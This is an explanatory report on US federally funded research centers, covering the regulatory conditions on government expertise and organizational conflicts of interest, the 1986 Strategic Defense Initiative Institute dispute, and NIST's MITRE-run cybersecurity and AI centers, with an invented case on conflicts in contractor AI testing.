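# Government capacity to judge contractor-run AI research centers, and the conflict-of-interest rules for their operators

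## The two conditions: government expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a US government agency funds under a long-term agreement and that a university, non-profit or company runs for the agency. The agency is the center's sponsor, and the outside body is its operator. The model dates from the Second World War, when the government set up laboratories such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge to develop the atomic bomb. It has since spread to fields from astronomy to cybersecurity.

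Governments now use outside organizations in a similar way to test and measure artificial intelligence (AI), sometimes through a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) and sometimes through looser arrangements. An agency that contracts out this work may not have staff who know enough to tell good work from bad, and the operator may have other clients, funders or ambitions that bias its judgment. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchasing by US agencies, addresses both risks. It requires the government to have enough expertise to judge a center's work, and the center to serve the public interest free of organizational conflicts of interest. A 1980s dispute over a proposed institute for missile-defense research is the background to both conditions, and a current proposal for a National AI Laboratory raises them again.

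### FFRDCs and other federal awards

Under the FAR's policy section, *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, an FFRDC exists to meet a special long-term research need that neither the agency's own staff nor its existing contractors can meet as effectively. Unlike a normal contractor, it gets access to government data, other suppliers' proprietary data, and agency employees, equipment and buildings for that purpose. In return, the center must work objectively and independently, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged position to compete with private firms, though it can work for other agencies when the private sector has nothing suitable to offer. The operator can be a university or a group of universities, another non-profit, or an industrial firm.

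Much of the appeal of contractor-run centers is that their employees are not civil servants, so many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them. The Congressional Research Service, in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2017), counted 42 centers under 12 agencies. The Department of Energy sponsored 16 of them, the Department of Defense sponsored 10, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, sponsored one. Together, the 42 centers received $11.1 billion in fiscal year 2015, or 8.6 percent of federal research and development spending.

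An ordinary contractor competes for a defined piece of work, gets the information the job requires and is free to sell to anyone else. An FFRDC gives up most of that freedom in return for steady funding and inside access, and federal law exempts it from the usual competition for its sponsor's work. A university affiliated research center (UARC) is similar in that it has a long-term tie to one agency and typically receives more than $6 million a year without competition. But it must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission, and it has more room than an FFRDC to compete for other public and private contracts. The Congressional Research Service counted 14 UARCs, of which the Defense Department sponsored 13 and NASA sponsored one. No federal statute defines UARCs, and the Defense Department manages its own under internal policies.

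Agencies use a contract when they are mainly buying something for the government's own benefit or use, and a grant or cooperative agreement when they mainly want to support research for some other public purpose. In a cooperative agreement, unlike a plain grant, the agency takes a substantial part in the work. Neither of the two FFRDC conditions applies to a cooperative agreement, and the procurement rules on conflicts do not apply to it automatically. Under government-wide grant rules, each agency sets its own conflict policy for such awards.

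A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is looser still. A federal laboratory and an outside partner agree to work together, and the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property. The partner may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. An AI company that lets a federal laboratory test its model under a CRADA is therefore collaborating in the testing rather than selling to the government.

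### Setting up a center

*35.017-2 Establishing or changing an FFRDC* lists the conditions for a new FFRDC. Since 2025 most agencies have used the *FAR Overhaul* text of Part 35, which moves the list to 35.404 and changes some of the wording. Both versions have ten conditions, (a) to (j), and make the sponsor responsible for ensuring they are met.

Item (a) requires that no existing source can effectively meet the agency's need. Unless a law requires the center, item (b) in the rewritten text requires the agency to post at least one public notice on the government's contracting website at least 90 days before it acts, and to ask for comments. Item (c) is the expertise condition. Under (d), the sponsor notifies the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the notice does not give that office power of approval. The sponsor must also have controls to keep costs reasonable (e),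 define the center's mission clearly enough that others can tell its work from work that belongs to ordinary contractors (f), and keep its support reasonably continuous (g). Item (h) covers separateness, public interest, conflicts and disclosure. Item (i) bars the center from manufacturing in quantity unless legislation allows it, and (j) requires approval from the head of the sponsoring agency.

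The same ten items apply when a sponsor changes the basic purpose and mission of an existing center. They do not apply to each new task, which only has to fit the center's purpose, mission, general scope or special competency. A sponsor whose center already has a broad mission in a field such as cybersecurity could therefore assign it AI testing without checking whether anyone in the agency can judge AI tests, at least until the next periodic review.

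### Who can judge the work

Condition (c) requires the sponsor to ensure that there is "sufficient Government expertise available to adequately and objectively evaluate the work" that the center will do. The regulation does not define sufficient expertise, and it does not specify a number of staff, their qualifications or a test for whether an agency meets the condition.

It also requires no separate certificate of expertise. The sponsor decides whether the condition is met, and the head of the same agency then approves the center as a whole under (j). Neither step involves an outside body with the power to disagree. An agency that knows little about a field must therefore judge whether it knows enough, and its lack of knowledge makes that judgment harder.

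Two words in the sentence give agencies leeway. The expertise must be "Government" expertise, but not necessarily the sponsor's own, so a department without AI specialists could plausibly rely on those of another. It must also be "available," which doesn't require agencies to keep experts on staff or assign them to the center. But the expertise must be sufficient to evaluate the work "adequately and objectively," which takes more than checking that a report arrived on time and within budget. For AI testing, someone in government would have to be able to tell whether a low score resulted from a weak model or a badly run test.

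The rewritten text drops the word "sufficient" and now requires the sponsor to "ensure the Government has expertise available to adequately and objectively evaluate" the center's work. The change probably matters little in law, since the expertise must still support an adequate evaluation. But it removes the one word a critic could have cited to demand a measure of how much expertise is enough.

The need for government expertise is in tension with the reason for having FFRDCs. An agency sets up a center because it cannot do the work as well itself, often because it cannot hire the people, yet it still needs staff skilled enough to judge the center's experts. The two demands are compatible because judging an experiment takes fewer people than running one, so a small group of strong specialists can review the output of a large laboratory. But the same salary limits that lead agencies to contract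 out the work also make those specialists hard to recruit, especially in fields where private pay is high.

Experience at the Department of Energy, the largest sponsor, shows that oversight can be too lax or too intrusive. A Senate subcommittee complained in 1992 of an "inadequate, inconsistent patchwork" of cost and auditing controls across FFRDCs. In 2004 Los Alamos shut down for seven months, at a cost of $370 million, after classified data was mishandled and a laser accident partly blinded a student. The department had begun in 2002 to rely more on analytical information that the laboratories collect about themselves. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration warned that the department needed to verify that the laboratories' systems for collecting this information could catch problems early. That same year, three think tanks from across the political spectrum objected that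 hundreds of staff in the department's site offices were second-guessing routine decisions and slowing research.

Most of these disputes recounted by the Congressional Research Service concern money, safety and management, so they are weak evidence about whether officials could judge the science. They do suggest that the number of overseers is a poor measure of expertise, since the Energy Department's critics thought it had a great many overseers and that they were part of the problem.

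### Separate, disinterested and open

Condition (h) requires the center to be an autonomous organization or an "identifiably separate operating unit" of a parent, to operate in the public interest, to be free from organizational conflict of interest, and to disclose its affairs to its primary sponsor.

Separateness helps with the other requirements, because a sponsor can examine the accounts and staff of a distinct unit far more easily than those of a team scattered through a university or a company. But it can also leave the parent organization outside the rules. The codified text requires the center to disclose its affairs "(as an FFRDC)," which appears to exclude the parent's other business. The Code of Federal Regulations' *35.017–1 Sponsoring agreements* (2016) has a similar gap. It requires a sponsoring agreement to forbid the center from competing with other firms for federal contracts,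 except for the contract to run the center, but the ban need not cover the parent or its other subsidiaries.

Conflict law treats corporate families more strictly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears protests from losing bidders, generally analyzes a contractor and its affiliates as one entity when the concern is biased judgment. A center can therefore be properly separate under (h) and still have a conflict because its parent takes money from someone else, which an agency could miss if it looks only at the center's own books.

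### The review every five years

A sponsoring agreement can last at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it for up to five years at a time. Before each extension the sponsor must carry out a comprehensive review under 35.017-4, which the rewritten text renumbers as 35.407. The review has five parts:

- whether the sponsor still has the technical needs that the center serves, and at what level;
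- whether other sources could meet them;
- how efficiently and effectively the center works, including its ability to keep its objectivity and independence, respond quickly, stay current in its field and understand its sponsor's needs;
- whether its management keeps the operation cost-effective;
- whether the original conditions for setting up the center still hold, and whether the sponsoring agreement complies with the rules.

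Under the last item, the expertise and conflict conditions both come up again at every renewal. For AI this may be the most useful part of the rules, since an agency that could judge the field five years ago may have lost its experts or fallen behind. Five years is also a long time between renewals, and the AI models that a center tests near the end of a term can be very different from those its sponsor had in mind at the start.

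The head of the sponsoring agency decides whether to continue sponsorship, so the agency is again assessing its own competence. The review rule does not require the agency to publish the result. If the sponsor withdraws, it must offer other agencies that use the center a chance to take over, and a center that finds no new sponsor closes. Renewals can continue for decades. In 2017, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was still working under a contract from 1964.

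### Organizational conflicts and their remedies

Under the FAR, an organization has an organizational conflict of interest if its other activities or relationships make it unable or potentially unable to give the government impartial help or advice, impair or might impair its objectivity in doing the contract work, or give it an unfair competitive advantage. Because the definition includes the word "potentially," an agency does not have to show that anyone has biased a finding.

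Lawyers sort these conflicts into three kinds. In a rulemaking proposal, the Department of Defense traced these categories to a 1995 GAO decision on a protest by Aetna Government Health Plans. *Impaired objectivity* arises when a contractor judges something in which it has a stake, such as its own product or a rival's bid. *Biased ground rules* arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a purchase from which it or an affiliate could later profit. *Unequal access to information* arises when a contractor learns non-public information in one job that helps it win another.

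Subpart 9.5 of the FAR sets specific rules for recurring cases, such as the rule that a firm that drafted a work statement generally cannot bid on the resulting contract. The list is not exhaustive, and *Conflict and Intrigue in Government Contracts* (Szeliga 2006) stresses that officials must judge each case individually, using "common sense, good judgment, and sound discretion." The subpart applies to companies and non-profits, including non-profits created largely or wholly with government funds. It lists help with technical evaluations, which is close to what an AI testing center does, among the kinds of work most prone to conflicts.

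Personal conflicts of interest are separate from organizational ones. If an agency official who oversees AI tests owns shares in an AI company, the law on the conduct of individual officials applies, including a criminal statute. The FAR covers personal conflicts in Part 3. An organizational conflict can exist even when every employee is scrupulous and none owns shares, because the organization as a whole has the incentive. One employee's shareholding does not by itself give the employer an organizational conflict.

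The contracting officer, who awards and manages the contract, must look for conflicts as early as possible and "avoid, neutralize or mitigate" significant ones before the award. The regulation does not sharply distinguish these terms, but in practice an agency avoids a conflict by keeping the contractor out of one of two clashing roles. It neutralizes one by removing the advantage, such as by giving all bidders information that one of them already has. It mitigates one by reducing the danger to an acceptable level, usually under a written plan. When a potential conflict is significant, the contracting officer must analyze it in writing, and a more senior procurement official must approve, change or reject the proposed remedy.

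The winning bidder keeps the contract if the conflict can be remedied. Otherwise, the head of the agency or a delegate can waive the conflict after finding that the award is still in the government's best interest. In February 2001, GAO upheld a protest by Johnson Controls World Services because the winning company had a conflict. It rejected a second protest over the same purchase that August, after the company had put a mitigation plan in place. Concealing a conflict can also lead to liability for fraud. In 2003, a federal appeals court upheld a fraud judgment against Westinghouse Savannah River, which had failed to disclose a proposed subcontractor's conflict.

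It is unclear how these remedies apply to FFRDCs. Under the general rules, officials are expected to manage conflicts when they occur, and a waiver is available. Condition (h) requires a center to be "free from organizational conflict of interest" and mentions neither mitigation nor a waiver. It could be read to treat a center with a well-managed conflict as free of it, which is probably the only workable reading for a large university. But it is hard to see how an agency head who uses the waiver to accept an unresolved conflict could also find that the center is free of one.

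### An invented case

Suppose a non-profit laboratory has a contract with an agency to test an AI model made by Developer A. Developer A also gives the laboratory a research grant. The laboratory is helping the agency write the standard for all such tests. Developer B, a rival of A, has let the laboratory examine an unreleased model so that it can calibrate its methods.

The grant creates an impaired-objectivity conflict because a harsh report on A's model could put the next grant at risk, even if no one at the laboratory thinks about it. Separating the testing team from the grant team does little to help, since the laboratory as a whole receives the money and its leaders are responsible for both teams. Declining the grant would avoid the conflict entirely. Recusal could also work, with another organization testing A's models while the laboratory tests everyone else's. Recusal works less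 well if A makes many of the important models, because the agency would then be paying a tester that cannot test many of them.

Szeliga also lists oversight by the agency itself as a remedy for impaired objectivity. Officials could choose the test questions, inspect the raw outputs and rerun a sample of the tests. This reduces the danger of a slanted evaluation only if the officials would recognize one, so an agency that fails the expertise condition also loses a main tool for managing conflicts of interest. It can still demand that the laboratory give up the grant.

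Work on the standard creates a "biased ground rules" conflict if the laboratory or an affiliate could later bid for testing contracts that use the standard. The laboratory might favor methods it already performs well, or equipment that only it owns. The usual remedy is to let the laboratory write the standard or compete for the work under it, but not both. Separate teams help very little, because the advantage is in the finished text. Bringing in several other drafters may dilute the laboratory's influence, and the FAR's rule on work statements exempts those that more than one contractor prepared. If the laboratory will never sell anything under the standard, this kind of conflict disappears. The grant from A could still bias the drafting, but that is again impaired objectivity, which needs its own remedy.

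Access to B's model creates unequal access to information if the laboratory can use what it learns to win other work, for example by tailoring a bid for a contract to test B's next product. A firewall is most useful against this kind of conflict. The laboratory can restrict the model to named staff, store it on separate systems and keep those staff away from bids. The other standard remedy, releasing the information to every competitor, would not work here because it would reveal B's secrets. B will worry more immediately that its secrets will reach A through the laboratory. That is mainly a confidentiality problem, and it calls for a binding agreement with B in addition to the firewall.

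The agency could waive any remaining conflict, perhaps because no other organization can run the tests. If the laboratory were an FFRDC, the waiver would be inconsistent with condition (h). If the agency had funded the same work through a cooperative agreement, subpart 9.5 would not apply automatically, so the agency would have to write equivalent terms into the award or rely on its general policy for grants.

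### The law in December 2026

Congress tried to modernize the conflict rules with a December 27, 2022, act on preventing organizational conflicts of interest in federal acquisition. According to the law firm Schwabe's guide, *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*, the act directed the FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation, to update the definitions of the three kinds of conflict. The Council also had to provide guidance and examples, including on contractors' ties to private and foreign entities.

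The Council published its proposal on January 15, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It would move the conflict rules from subpart 9.5, which is among the rules on contractors' qualifications, to a new subpart 3.12, among those on business ethics. The law firm Steptoe noted in *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* that the draft would also write into the regulation much of what GAO and the courts had developed case by case, including the principle that agencies should not disqualify a contractor on suspicion without hard facts. Purchases below a set dollar threshold would be exempt.

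That proposal has not become law. The Council had withdrawn an earlier attempt at reform in March 2021 because so much time had passed. The 2025 proposal was still on the regulatory agenda published in the Federal Register in September 2025, but by then Executive Order 14275 of 2025 had required a rewrite of the whole FAR, which the administration calls the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. The rewritten Part 3 leaves out the conflict proposal, and the Council plans to take up the subject later, as the law firm Fox Rothschild reported in *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. Nearly four years after the act, the old definitions and remedies remain in effect in *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the official FAR edition that took effect on March 13, 2026.

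The FFRDC rules are further along. In the first phase of the overhaul, the Council posted new model texts part by part, and agencies adopted them through class deviations, which are agency-wide departures from the codified regulation. The Department of Energy (2025) had a copy of the new Part 35 by August 2025. The law firm Wiley Rein reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026) that nearly all agencies have adopted the model texts.

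The second phase turns these texts into permanent regulation through public notice and comment. The White House announced the first of three packages in June 2026 (*OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes*, 2026). The second followed on September 18 and covered Parts 9 and 35, with comments due by October 19. It brought the total to eight of the 12 planned rules, and the Council gave no date for final versions. Federal News Network reported in *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) that the overhaul was still unfinished on October 1 and that the administration had asked Kevin Rhodes, who had been leading it, to stay on in a limited role to help finish it.

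The codified regulation still has the conditions at 35.017-2 and the review at 35.017-4. An agency that has adopted the deviation follows 35.404 and 35.407 instead. Under either text, the agency must have the expertise to judge its center's work and must keep that center free of organizational conflicts of interest.

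## The Strategic Defense Initiative Institute and the origin of the conditions

Officials worried about buying research they could not judge long before a regulation required them to consider the problem. In April 1962 David Bell, President Kennedy's budget director, sent the president a report on government contracting for research and development. Missile and space programs had by then moved much scientific work to companies, universities and new non-profits, and the report dealt with how much the government still had to be able to do itself. The hardest test involving conflicts of interest came in 1986, when the Defense Department tried to set up a research center to advise the managers of its missile defense program.

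### The Bell Report

*Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962* (Lofgren, 2021) summarizes Bell's advice as continued heavy reliance on private contractors, with enough competence kept inside government. Bell thought that officials had to decide what research to pay for and who should do it, and then supervise the work and evaluate the results. The government could not hand these tasks to a contractor, because officials, unlike contractors, answer to the President and Congress for them.

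The report also warned that contracting was reducing the government expertise it depended on. Contractors could pay scientists more than the civil service could and often had more interesting work, so good people left the government's laboratories. An agency that loses its best scientists has more reason to contract out, and the new contracts can draw away more scientists, until the agency can neither do the work nor tell whether someone else has done it well. Bell's remedy was to give government researchers higher pay and more challenging assignments.

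A subcommittee of the Defense Science Board (1962), which advises the Defense Department, reviewed Bell's report in a study of the department's own laboratories and agreed with most of it. The next year, the House Committee on Government Operations (1963) held six days of hearings on how the Defense Department and NASA had responded to the report.

The Defense Department's later experience suggests that an agency can regain lost expertise. According to GAO's November 1986 report on the missile defense plan, *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, the department set up 39 research centers between 1942 and 1963 in fields where the government did not yet have expertise. By 1976 it had cut the number it sponsored to six. GAO attributed the cut partly to the growth of the department's in-house capabilities, and also to concern in Congress and the failure of many centers to keep up with the department's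 needs. GAO did not say how much each reason mattered, so this is only modest evidence against Bell's gloomier prediction.

### From policy letter to regulation

For two decades after Bell, no detailed common policy governed these centers. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 1967 memorandum to the science agencies gave them the name FFRDC and a set of criteria. Each sponsor still largely made its own arrangements. In April 1984 the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office that oversees government purchasing, issued Policy Letter 84-1, the first full set of rules for all agencies.

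In GAO's summary, the letter required the government to monitor a center's results directly. It also contained the requirements on separateness, public interest, conflicts of interest and disclosure that are now in condition (h). In their monitoring, officials were not to disrupt the center's work or create a "personal services relationship," in which they direct a contractor's staff as if the staff were government employees. In 1990 a new section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation made the letter's principles binding, and that section has contained the expertise and conflict conditions ever since.

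The expertise condition matters more for an FFRDC than for most suppliers because the government has to compare quality, which takes more knowledge of the subject than comparing prices. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995) points out that agencies normally set a minimum quality and take the lowest price, but with FFRDCs they seek the highest quality and cap total spending.

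Some of the 1984 rules also tied centers closely to their sponsors. A center had to get at least 70 percent of its money from the government, usually most of it from a single agency, and the letter called for it to know its sponsor's needs and respond quickly to requests. An older view was that distance was healthier. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the RAND Corporation, which began as an Air Force research center, was put in California so that daily requests from Washington would not interrupt it.

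### A center for the missile defense program

The Strategic Defense Initiative was the Reagan administration's research program on defenses against ballistic missiles. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, a Defense Department office whose director reported directly to the Secretary of Defense, had managed it since 1984. The office planned the program but did no research itself. The military services and two defense agencies carried out most of the program. The office's budget doubled from $1.4 billion in fiscal year 1985 to $2.8 billion in 1986.

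This office proposed the institute. In November 1985, at the director's request, a working group began looking for a source of long-term technical advice. It consisted of office staff and members of the office's advisory committee, who were private citizens with scientific and technical expertise. The group compared eight options, from hiring more staff to using a company, and chose a new FFRDC.

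The department then moved fast. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a July fact sheet with the same main title as the later report, records that the Secretary of Defense approved the center after an oral briefing in early January 1986. The public notice came out on March 18. On April 4, before the series of notices ended in mid-June, a firm called the SDI Institute incorporated in Washington. Brigadier General Malcolm O'Neil, the office's deputy for programs and systems, later gave a slightly different chronology in his *Statement on the Strategic Defense Initiative Institute* (1987). He said the department completed its evaluation of the alternatives on March 1, which would be about two months after the Secretary had approved the result.

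The Secretary used his legal authority to invite a group of prominent scientists and engineers to submit a proposal to operate the institute, rather than hold a full competition, though others could submit proposals too. He wanted to move quickly, and the competition for the department's newest center, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, had taken about ten months. His approach was not unusual, since eight of the nine original contracts that GAO examined for existing defense centers had also gone to a chosen operator without competition. Awkwardly, many of the people invited sat on the same advisory committee that had supplied members of the working group.

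The missile defense office would also have paid for the institute, by charging each part of its program according to its expected use of the institute's services. The director expected the cost to stay below 1 percent of the office's budget, or about $28 million in 1986. The institute would start with about 50 professionals and might grow to 300. It would have some computing facilities but no laboratories. Its staff would assess other organizations' research, advise on how the parts of a defense might fit together, and frame issues for the office to decide.

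### What Congress and GAO questioned

Reichhardt reported in *Pentagon Revives Plans To Create SDI Institute* (1987) that members of Congress questioned the need for the institute, its staffing and its independence. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1987, Congress barred the Secretary from spending anything on the institute unless separate legislation specifically authorized the money. The act also required reports from the department and from GAO, then the General Accounting Office.

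GAO found the federal guidelines on independence too broad to judge the plan by, so it collected opinions from 11 consultants and the heads of nine existing defense centers. GAO itself did not oppose the institute. The consultants included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and John Deutch, the provost of MIT. Several had worked for defense centers or contractors, and one was a vice president of Martin Marietta, a large defense company. The group was informed but unlikely to be hostile to contracting out.

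Their sharpest criticism concerned how the operator would be chosen. The missile defense office planned to review all proposals alone, through a board chaired by its deputy for programs and systems. Nine of the 11 consultants wanted some form of peer review. Suggested reviewers included the Energy Department, the National Academy of Engineering and the National Bureau of Standards, which is now NIST. One consultant observed that the missile defense office, unlike other defense agencies, had no experience working with FFRDCs. GAO thought the call for peer review had merit. The Defense Department answered that the office already had the right people to evaluate proposals.

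That answer fits poorly with the department's case for the institute. The department said it needed a center because it could not attract enough highly qualified scientists and engineers into government, yet it trusted the same office to choose the center and judge its work without outside help. Both claims could be true if the office had a few strong experts of its own, but the department would have had to show that it did, and the plan relied on the department's word.

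The second dispute was over control of the institute's leaders. The office first wanted its director to approve the institute's president and the heads of its technical divisions. It later reduced this to a veto over the president, with a right to comment on the others. All nine heads of existing centers said a veto over staff would compromise a center's independence, although two would accept a veto over the top job. Six consultants expected harm and five did not. Of the nine centers, only the Center for Naval Analyses worked under such a veto, which the Navy held over its president and vice president.

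A sponsor's formal veto over appointments may matter less than the argument over it suggests. One center head and one consultant told GAO that sponsors already have an informal veto because they influence executive salaries and the center's funding. Others said that no sensible board would appoint someone its main customer could not work with.

The office also intended to approve the institute's work plan every six months. The heads of existing centers insisted that sponsor and center should agree on such plans together, and six of them said that a sponsor may choose a project but not the methods or staff. They also wanted money for research that the center starts on its own. All nine centers had some provision for this, ranging from 1.5 percent of the budget at the Institute for Defense Analyses to as much as 25 percent at RAND's Army center. Such money lets a center study questions that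 its sponsor has not thought of or does not want to ask. The Secretary at first opposed a fixed share for the institute, citing past cuts to the program's budget. The department later promised some funding but left the amount to contract negotiations.

### The proposed conflict rules

The department planned to write its protections into the agreement between the office and the institute. They were strict about industry:

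- The institute could do no other work related to missile defense and could not serve any client that did such work.
- Its employees could hold no position with an organization that had a financial interest in the program.
- Employees would have to protect other contractors' confidential information, and those who reviewed research proposals would have to disclose their finances.

The first rule mattered because the institute's advice could affect which companies and laboratories won contracts, and the institute might also audit their research. The department put no limits on where employees could work after they left, arguing that such limits would be hard to enforce and would deter experienced recruits. None of the nine centers had such limits, and their heads saw little or no danger in that.

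The rules on ties to the sponsor were looser. No employee, officer or trustee of the institute could hold a position in the missile defense office, but up to half of the trustees could sit on the office's advisory committee if they took no part in its advice about the institute. Staff from the office might occasionally work at the institute to fill an urgent gap. The department saw no apparent conflict between the institute and the office, because the institute existed to meet the office's technical needs.

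### One master

Supporters of the institute had a strong case against the alternatives. US businesses held 83 percent of the $959 million in 1985 obligations that GAO could classify. A company that advised the office would have to either give up hardware contracts, where most of the money was, or help judge a program from which it hoped to profit. Rivals would also hesitate to show it their technical secrets. According to a question in the British House of Lords (Hansard, 1986), American officials were promising an institute free of all "commercial taint."

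Existing research centers had less obvious conflicts of interest, but O'Neil argued that any of them would have ongoing work and a deeper background in some technologies than in others. The Energy Department's laboratories held $63 million of the 1985 contracts. A laboratory that has spent years on lasers may overrate them even if it makes no profit from them. A new center would start with no earlier work to favor.

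GAO's findings were more mixed than O'Neil suggested when he told the Senate they were "entirely supportive" of a new center. The consultants ranked a new FFRDC and a new division inside an existing one joint first for overall effectiveness. They also scored each option on separate criteria, from +2 if it would greatly help to −2 if it would greatly hinder. The table gives the totals for three of these criteria.

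| Option | Independent, objective advice | Dedication to the office's needs | Attracting and keeping talent | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New FFRDC | +12 | +20 | +10 | 1 (tied) |
| New division in an existing FFRDC | +13.5 | +10 | +16 | 1 (tied) |
| Existing FFRDC | +9 | +7.5 | +11 | 3 |
| Other non-profit | +8 | +7 | +4 | 4 |
| For-profit company | −4 | −5 | +12 | 5 |
| University | +11 | +7 | 0 | 6 |
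| More staff in the missile defense office | −5 | +16 | −11 | 7 |
| New Defense Department or military unit | −3 | +8 | −14 | 8 |

The office's own staff scored well on dedication to the office, which the department had listed as a way to avoid conflicts of interest, but came last on independent advice. One consultant said that the staff would tend to tell the boss what he wants to hear. Exclusive dedication keeps out the interests of other customers, but it does not address the sponsor's own interest in good news and may make that problem worse.

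Critics objected to the institute for much the same reason. The office's managers had proposed the center, would pay for it and could reject its president, and they would have reason to welcome reports that their program was working. Two consultants thought a center created specifically for the office would appear to lack independence. Another said the office was not trusted and wanted the institute to project the objectivity that the office lacked. The head of one existing center thought the greatest danger was a president who supported the administration's position "right or wrong."

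One consultant drew the opposite conclusion, saying that a new center would have only one master and would therefore be free of other organizations' biases. The consultant was right about independence from industry, but a center with one sponsor is less independent of that sponsor than a center with several, which can survive disappointing one of them. Three center heads said that their strength lay in their staffs' diverse viewpoints, and that the institute, with less varied clients, would have to work harder to maintain that diversity.

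The Office of Technology Assessment later wrote that centers' standing as honest brokers "depends at least as much on their insulation from their customers" as on their distance from industry. Its example was an official or officer who has to judge equipment that his or her own boss ordered. Contracting out is supposed to remove that pressure, but it does so only partly if the boss can choose the contractor's president and cut its budget.

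The department seems not to have settled what the institute was for. O'Neil said that it was "not to perform any oversight," which was the job of Congress and others, but he had also rejected existing centers because none had the breadth of expertise for "program review and oversight." Supporters could reply that the institute, as an adviser, needed to be frank with the office in private, and that closeness might help. But private frankness was not enough if Congress was going to rely on the institute's findings to decide whether missile defense could work.

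O'Neil also cited the Congressional Research Service, which had reviewed the plan in May 1986 and called the decision to set up a new center "consistent" with the department's stated mission, the qualities it wanted in an adviser and its claim that it could not hire qualified people. Someone who doubted that claim, or who thought, as Bell had in 1962, that better pay could fix the hiring problem, would not have to accept the conclusion.

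### The attempt to revive it

In 1987 the administration looked for members of Congress to sponsor a bill to revive the plan. Reichhardt found that nobody in Congress or the administration listed it as an immediate priority, because the debate had shifted to whether to deploy missile defenses early. Two Senate subcommittees held a joint hearing on the institute on May 6, covered in the U.S. Senate's *Need for and operation of a Strategic Defense Initiative Institute* (1987). O'Neil asked the subcommittees for the authorizing legislation. GAO's summary of its testimony, *Proposed Strategic Defense Initiative Institute*, repeats the consultants' call for peer review and the center heads' objections to the veto.

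The institute did not become a lasting part of the FFRDC system. In 1995 the Defense Department sponsored ten FFRDCs, the same ten that GAO had listed in 1986, and none was a missile defense institute. By then, a law barred the department from creating new FFRDCs.

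## MITRE's centers for the National Institute of Standards and Technology

In 2014 NIST set up a new FFRDC, which the missile defense office had failed to do. The center's subject was cybersecurity, a field NIST knew well, and NIST chose the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that already ran six FFRDCs, to operate it. In 2025 NIST used the same contract to have MITRE start two centers for applied AI, one of which is now trying to speed up drone production.

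### Founding the cybersecurity center

NIST, the state of Maryland and Montgomery County established the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence in February 2012. Its engineers work with companies on ways to combine commercial security products, and they publish guides that other businesses can follow. NIST wanted an FFRDC to support this work. It announced the plan on April 22, 2013, in *Proposed Establishment of a Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2013). The rules then required three notices over 90 days, so NIST published a second on June 21, and the third appeared in the Federal Register on July 16.

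NIST justified the center by stating that no existing FFRDC or contract offered the range of services it needed. The operator would do research and engineering, run the building and help manage projects. Its duties would range from persuading industry to invest in security controls to custodial work. Other agencies could also use the center. NIST asked the public to comment on the scope and to identify anyone already doing such work. It did not discuss in any of the three notices whether its own staff could judge the operator's results, although that ability is one of the conditions for setting up an FFRDC.

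NIST expected to ask for proposals in the summer of 2013 but did so only in April 2014. According to AFCEA's *Agency Seeking Advanced Input*, NIST's partial draft proposed a maximum of $400 million and a base period of five years. The final version raised the ceiling to $5 billion over 25 years, divided into five-year periods. Three organizations bid, according to HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts. On September 24, 2014, 17 months after the first notice, NIST announced that the winner was MITRE, which had partnered with the University System of Maryland.

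### Objections to the plan

Only three of the 46 people and organizations that commented opposed the center itself. NIST answered them in January 2014 in a fourth notice with the same title (2014).

Two commenters said hundreds of private firms could do the work. NIST did not dispute the firms' skills but replied that companies "motivated by profit and future competitive opportunities" would be less objective. Two commenters argued that a firm could deal with any conflict of interest by selling the business that caused it or accepting the usual contract terms. NIST answered that the operator might see the intellectual property of many competing companies, and that an FFRDC operator would have no competitive use for it.

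NIST wrote that the FFRDC would avoid potential conflicts because its operator would not be seeking profit or competitive advantage, in effect treating non-profit status as the remedy. This reasoning is stronger for trade secrets than for objectivity in general. A company that shares its designs has good reason to prefer a recipient that will never sell a rival product. But non-profits also want to win more work and to please the agencies that award it, and the conflict rules cover them as well as companies.

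Another commenter doubted that NIST had shown a need for a new center. NIST replied that it had reviewed 40 existing FFRDCs and found only one whose mission and vision statement included cybersecurity, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. NIST judged that institute's mission too narrow, because the new center would have to get businesses to adopt products already on the market. Comparing mission statements is a weak way to look for expertise, because a center that advises a defense or aviation agency may employ many security engineers without mentioning them in its mission. MITRE itself was running six other FFRDCs by the time it won the contract.

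A commenter warned that the center would expose NIST to "significant cost vulnerabilities," an objection that looks more important now than it probably did in 2014. NIST acknowledged that bidders would compete only for the base contract and that it could place later orders without further competition. It promised to negotiate the cost and terms of every order before work began.

### Judging the cybersecurity work

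NIST could have made a good case for its own expertise. It had published computer security standards since the 1970s, when it was the National Bureau of Standards, and the Center of Excellence had been open for two and a half years before MITRE arrived. NIST kept federal staff in charge of the center's overall management. A spokeswoman told Selinger (2014), a trade journalist, that a core group of NIST employees would remain, "augmented" by the operator's experts. MITRE expected to employ about 40 security professionals at the FFRDC.

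The work is also easier to review. When a guide explains how to connect several commercial products, a NIST engineer can follow the instructions and see whether the system works. The vendors have their own reasons to complain about mistakes. Much of the early money went to work that needed little scientific judgment. The first three orders totaled about $29 million, and HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-DOC14467* lists one of them, for operations management and facilities planning, at $18.4 million.

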